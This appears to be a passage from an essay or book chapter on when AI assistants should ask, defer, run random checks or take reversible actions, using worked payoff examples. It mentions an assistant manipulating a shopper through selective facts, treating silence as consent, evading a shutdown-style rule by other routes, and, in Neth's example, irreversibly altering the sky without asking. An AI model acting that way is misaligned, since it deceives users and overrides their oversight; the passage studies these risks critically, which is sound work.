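A neutral question still gets a poor answer if the person lacks relevant facts. Garber and colleagues show this with a user who wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

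| | Code written for 1.0 | Code written for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks "Shall I run it?" without saying which code it has, her best policy is to agree only on version 2.0, which averages 1. The average is 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. So a system can have good reason not to ask a perfectly rational person if she knows too little. But if the assistant first tells her which version the code is for, she can approve exactly the two good combinations, and the average rises to 2.

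In this game, the problem disappears if the assistant tells the person everything it knows, but it may remain if the assistant tells her only part. Garber and colleagues found that the best strategy can involve less deferral with limited communication than with none. Giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can also help, but either change can reduce deferral too.

An assistant can't tell a person everything it knows, and the facts it selects may steer the person's answer. The shopper in ACCORD may have discovered a real need for carbon-fibre plates, or the assistant may have talked them into an expensive feature. An assistant can reduce this risk by giving the facts against its guess as well as for it, and by asking before it recommends anything.

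### Random checks of confident guesses

Better questions don't help with the newsletters, because at 99% confidence the assistant never asks. Developers can require it to ask about a small random share of the cases in which it is highly confident. Such a check only interrupts the person, whereas a random trial of afternoons imposes an option that the system predicts will be worse.

The assistant estimates that each check wastes effort, since it loses 0.05 to gain 0.02. The requirement to check therefore has to hold whatever the assistant believes. This resembles Carey's argument for a shutdown mechanism that doesn't depend on the robot's beliefs, and it has a similar weakness if the assistant can get the same result in a way the rule doesn't cover.

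If the assistant checks 5% of its confident decisions, the average penalty for checking is only 0.0025 per decision. But someone who dislikes what it does will experience an average of 19 unwanted decisions before the first check, which is more than four months for a weekly task.

Developers can find the mistake sooner by pooling checks across users. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that each of a thousand people likes having their newsletters moved, but 30% of them dislike it. If it asks ten of them at random, the chance that all ten approve is under 3%. If only 5% dislike it, developers need about 60 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one person who does.

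The checks also show that the assistant was overconfident because it counted silence as approval. People who dislike the arrangement were just as silent as people who welcome it, so developers can stop treating anyone's silence as approval, including that of people they never asked.

Answers to checks can be wrong too. Suppose the assistant is right 99% of the time and people answer wrongly 2% of the time. In 1,000 checks, about 20 people would object by mistake and about 10 would have a real objection. The assistant should therefore ask a follow-up question before it reverses a well-supported belief. It should also keep checks rare, because people who get too many questions may stop reading them.

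### Actions the person can undo

Sometimes an assistant can act first and make the action easy to reverse. Suppose it moves the newsletters but puts a message in Maya's inbox with a button that restores them. If she dislikes the change, she notices in time with probability 0.9 and undoes it at a loss of 0.1. Acting is then worth about 0.61, compared with 0.1 without the message and 0.65 for asking first. If she notices only half the time, acting is worth about 0.39.

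With the better notice, acting reversibly is better than asking once the guess is right more than about 83% of the time, because most people then avoid an unnecessary question. The estimate of the guess's accuracy has to come from checks or other sound evidence. An assistant that relied on its own confidence would have passed the threshold after two silences.

Silence after a notice is informative only if the person saw the notice. The assistant should record whether Maya opened it and leave its belief unchanged if she didn't. Otherwise the undo button will produce the same false evidence for that belief as the hidden folder.

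Delaying an action gives people time to object, but the length of the delay matters less than what the assistant does if they don't respond. If it sends an email after an hour unless Maya objects, it treats her silence as consent even when she is just busy. If it waits for her approval and she is busy, an email she would have welcomed goes out late or not at all. Acting unless she objects suits minor actions that she can easily reverse. Waiting for approval is better for actions with serious consequences, unless the wait would do more harm.

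Some actions can't be corrected afterwards. Neth discusses an assistant with a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. The assistant is confident that people would accept this and suspects that their answers might be misleading, so it goes ahead without asking. Declining Maya's conference talk was also irreversible, on a smaller scale, although the organisers could probably have waited a day for her answer.
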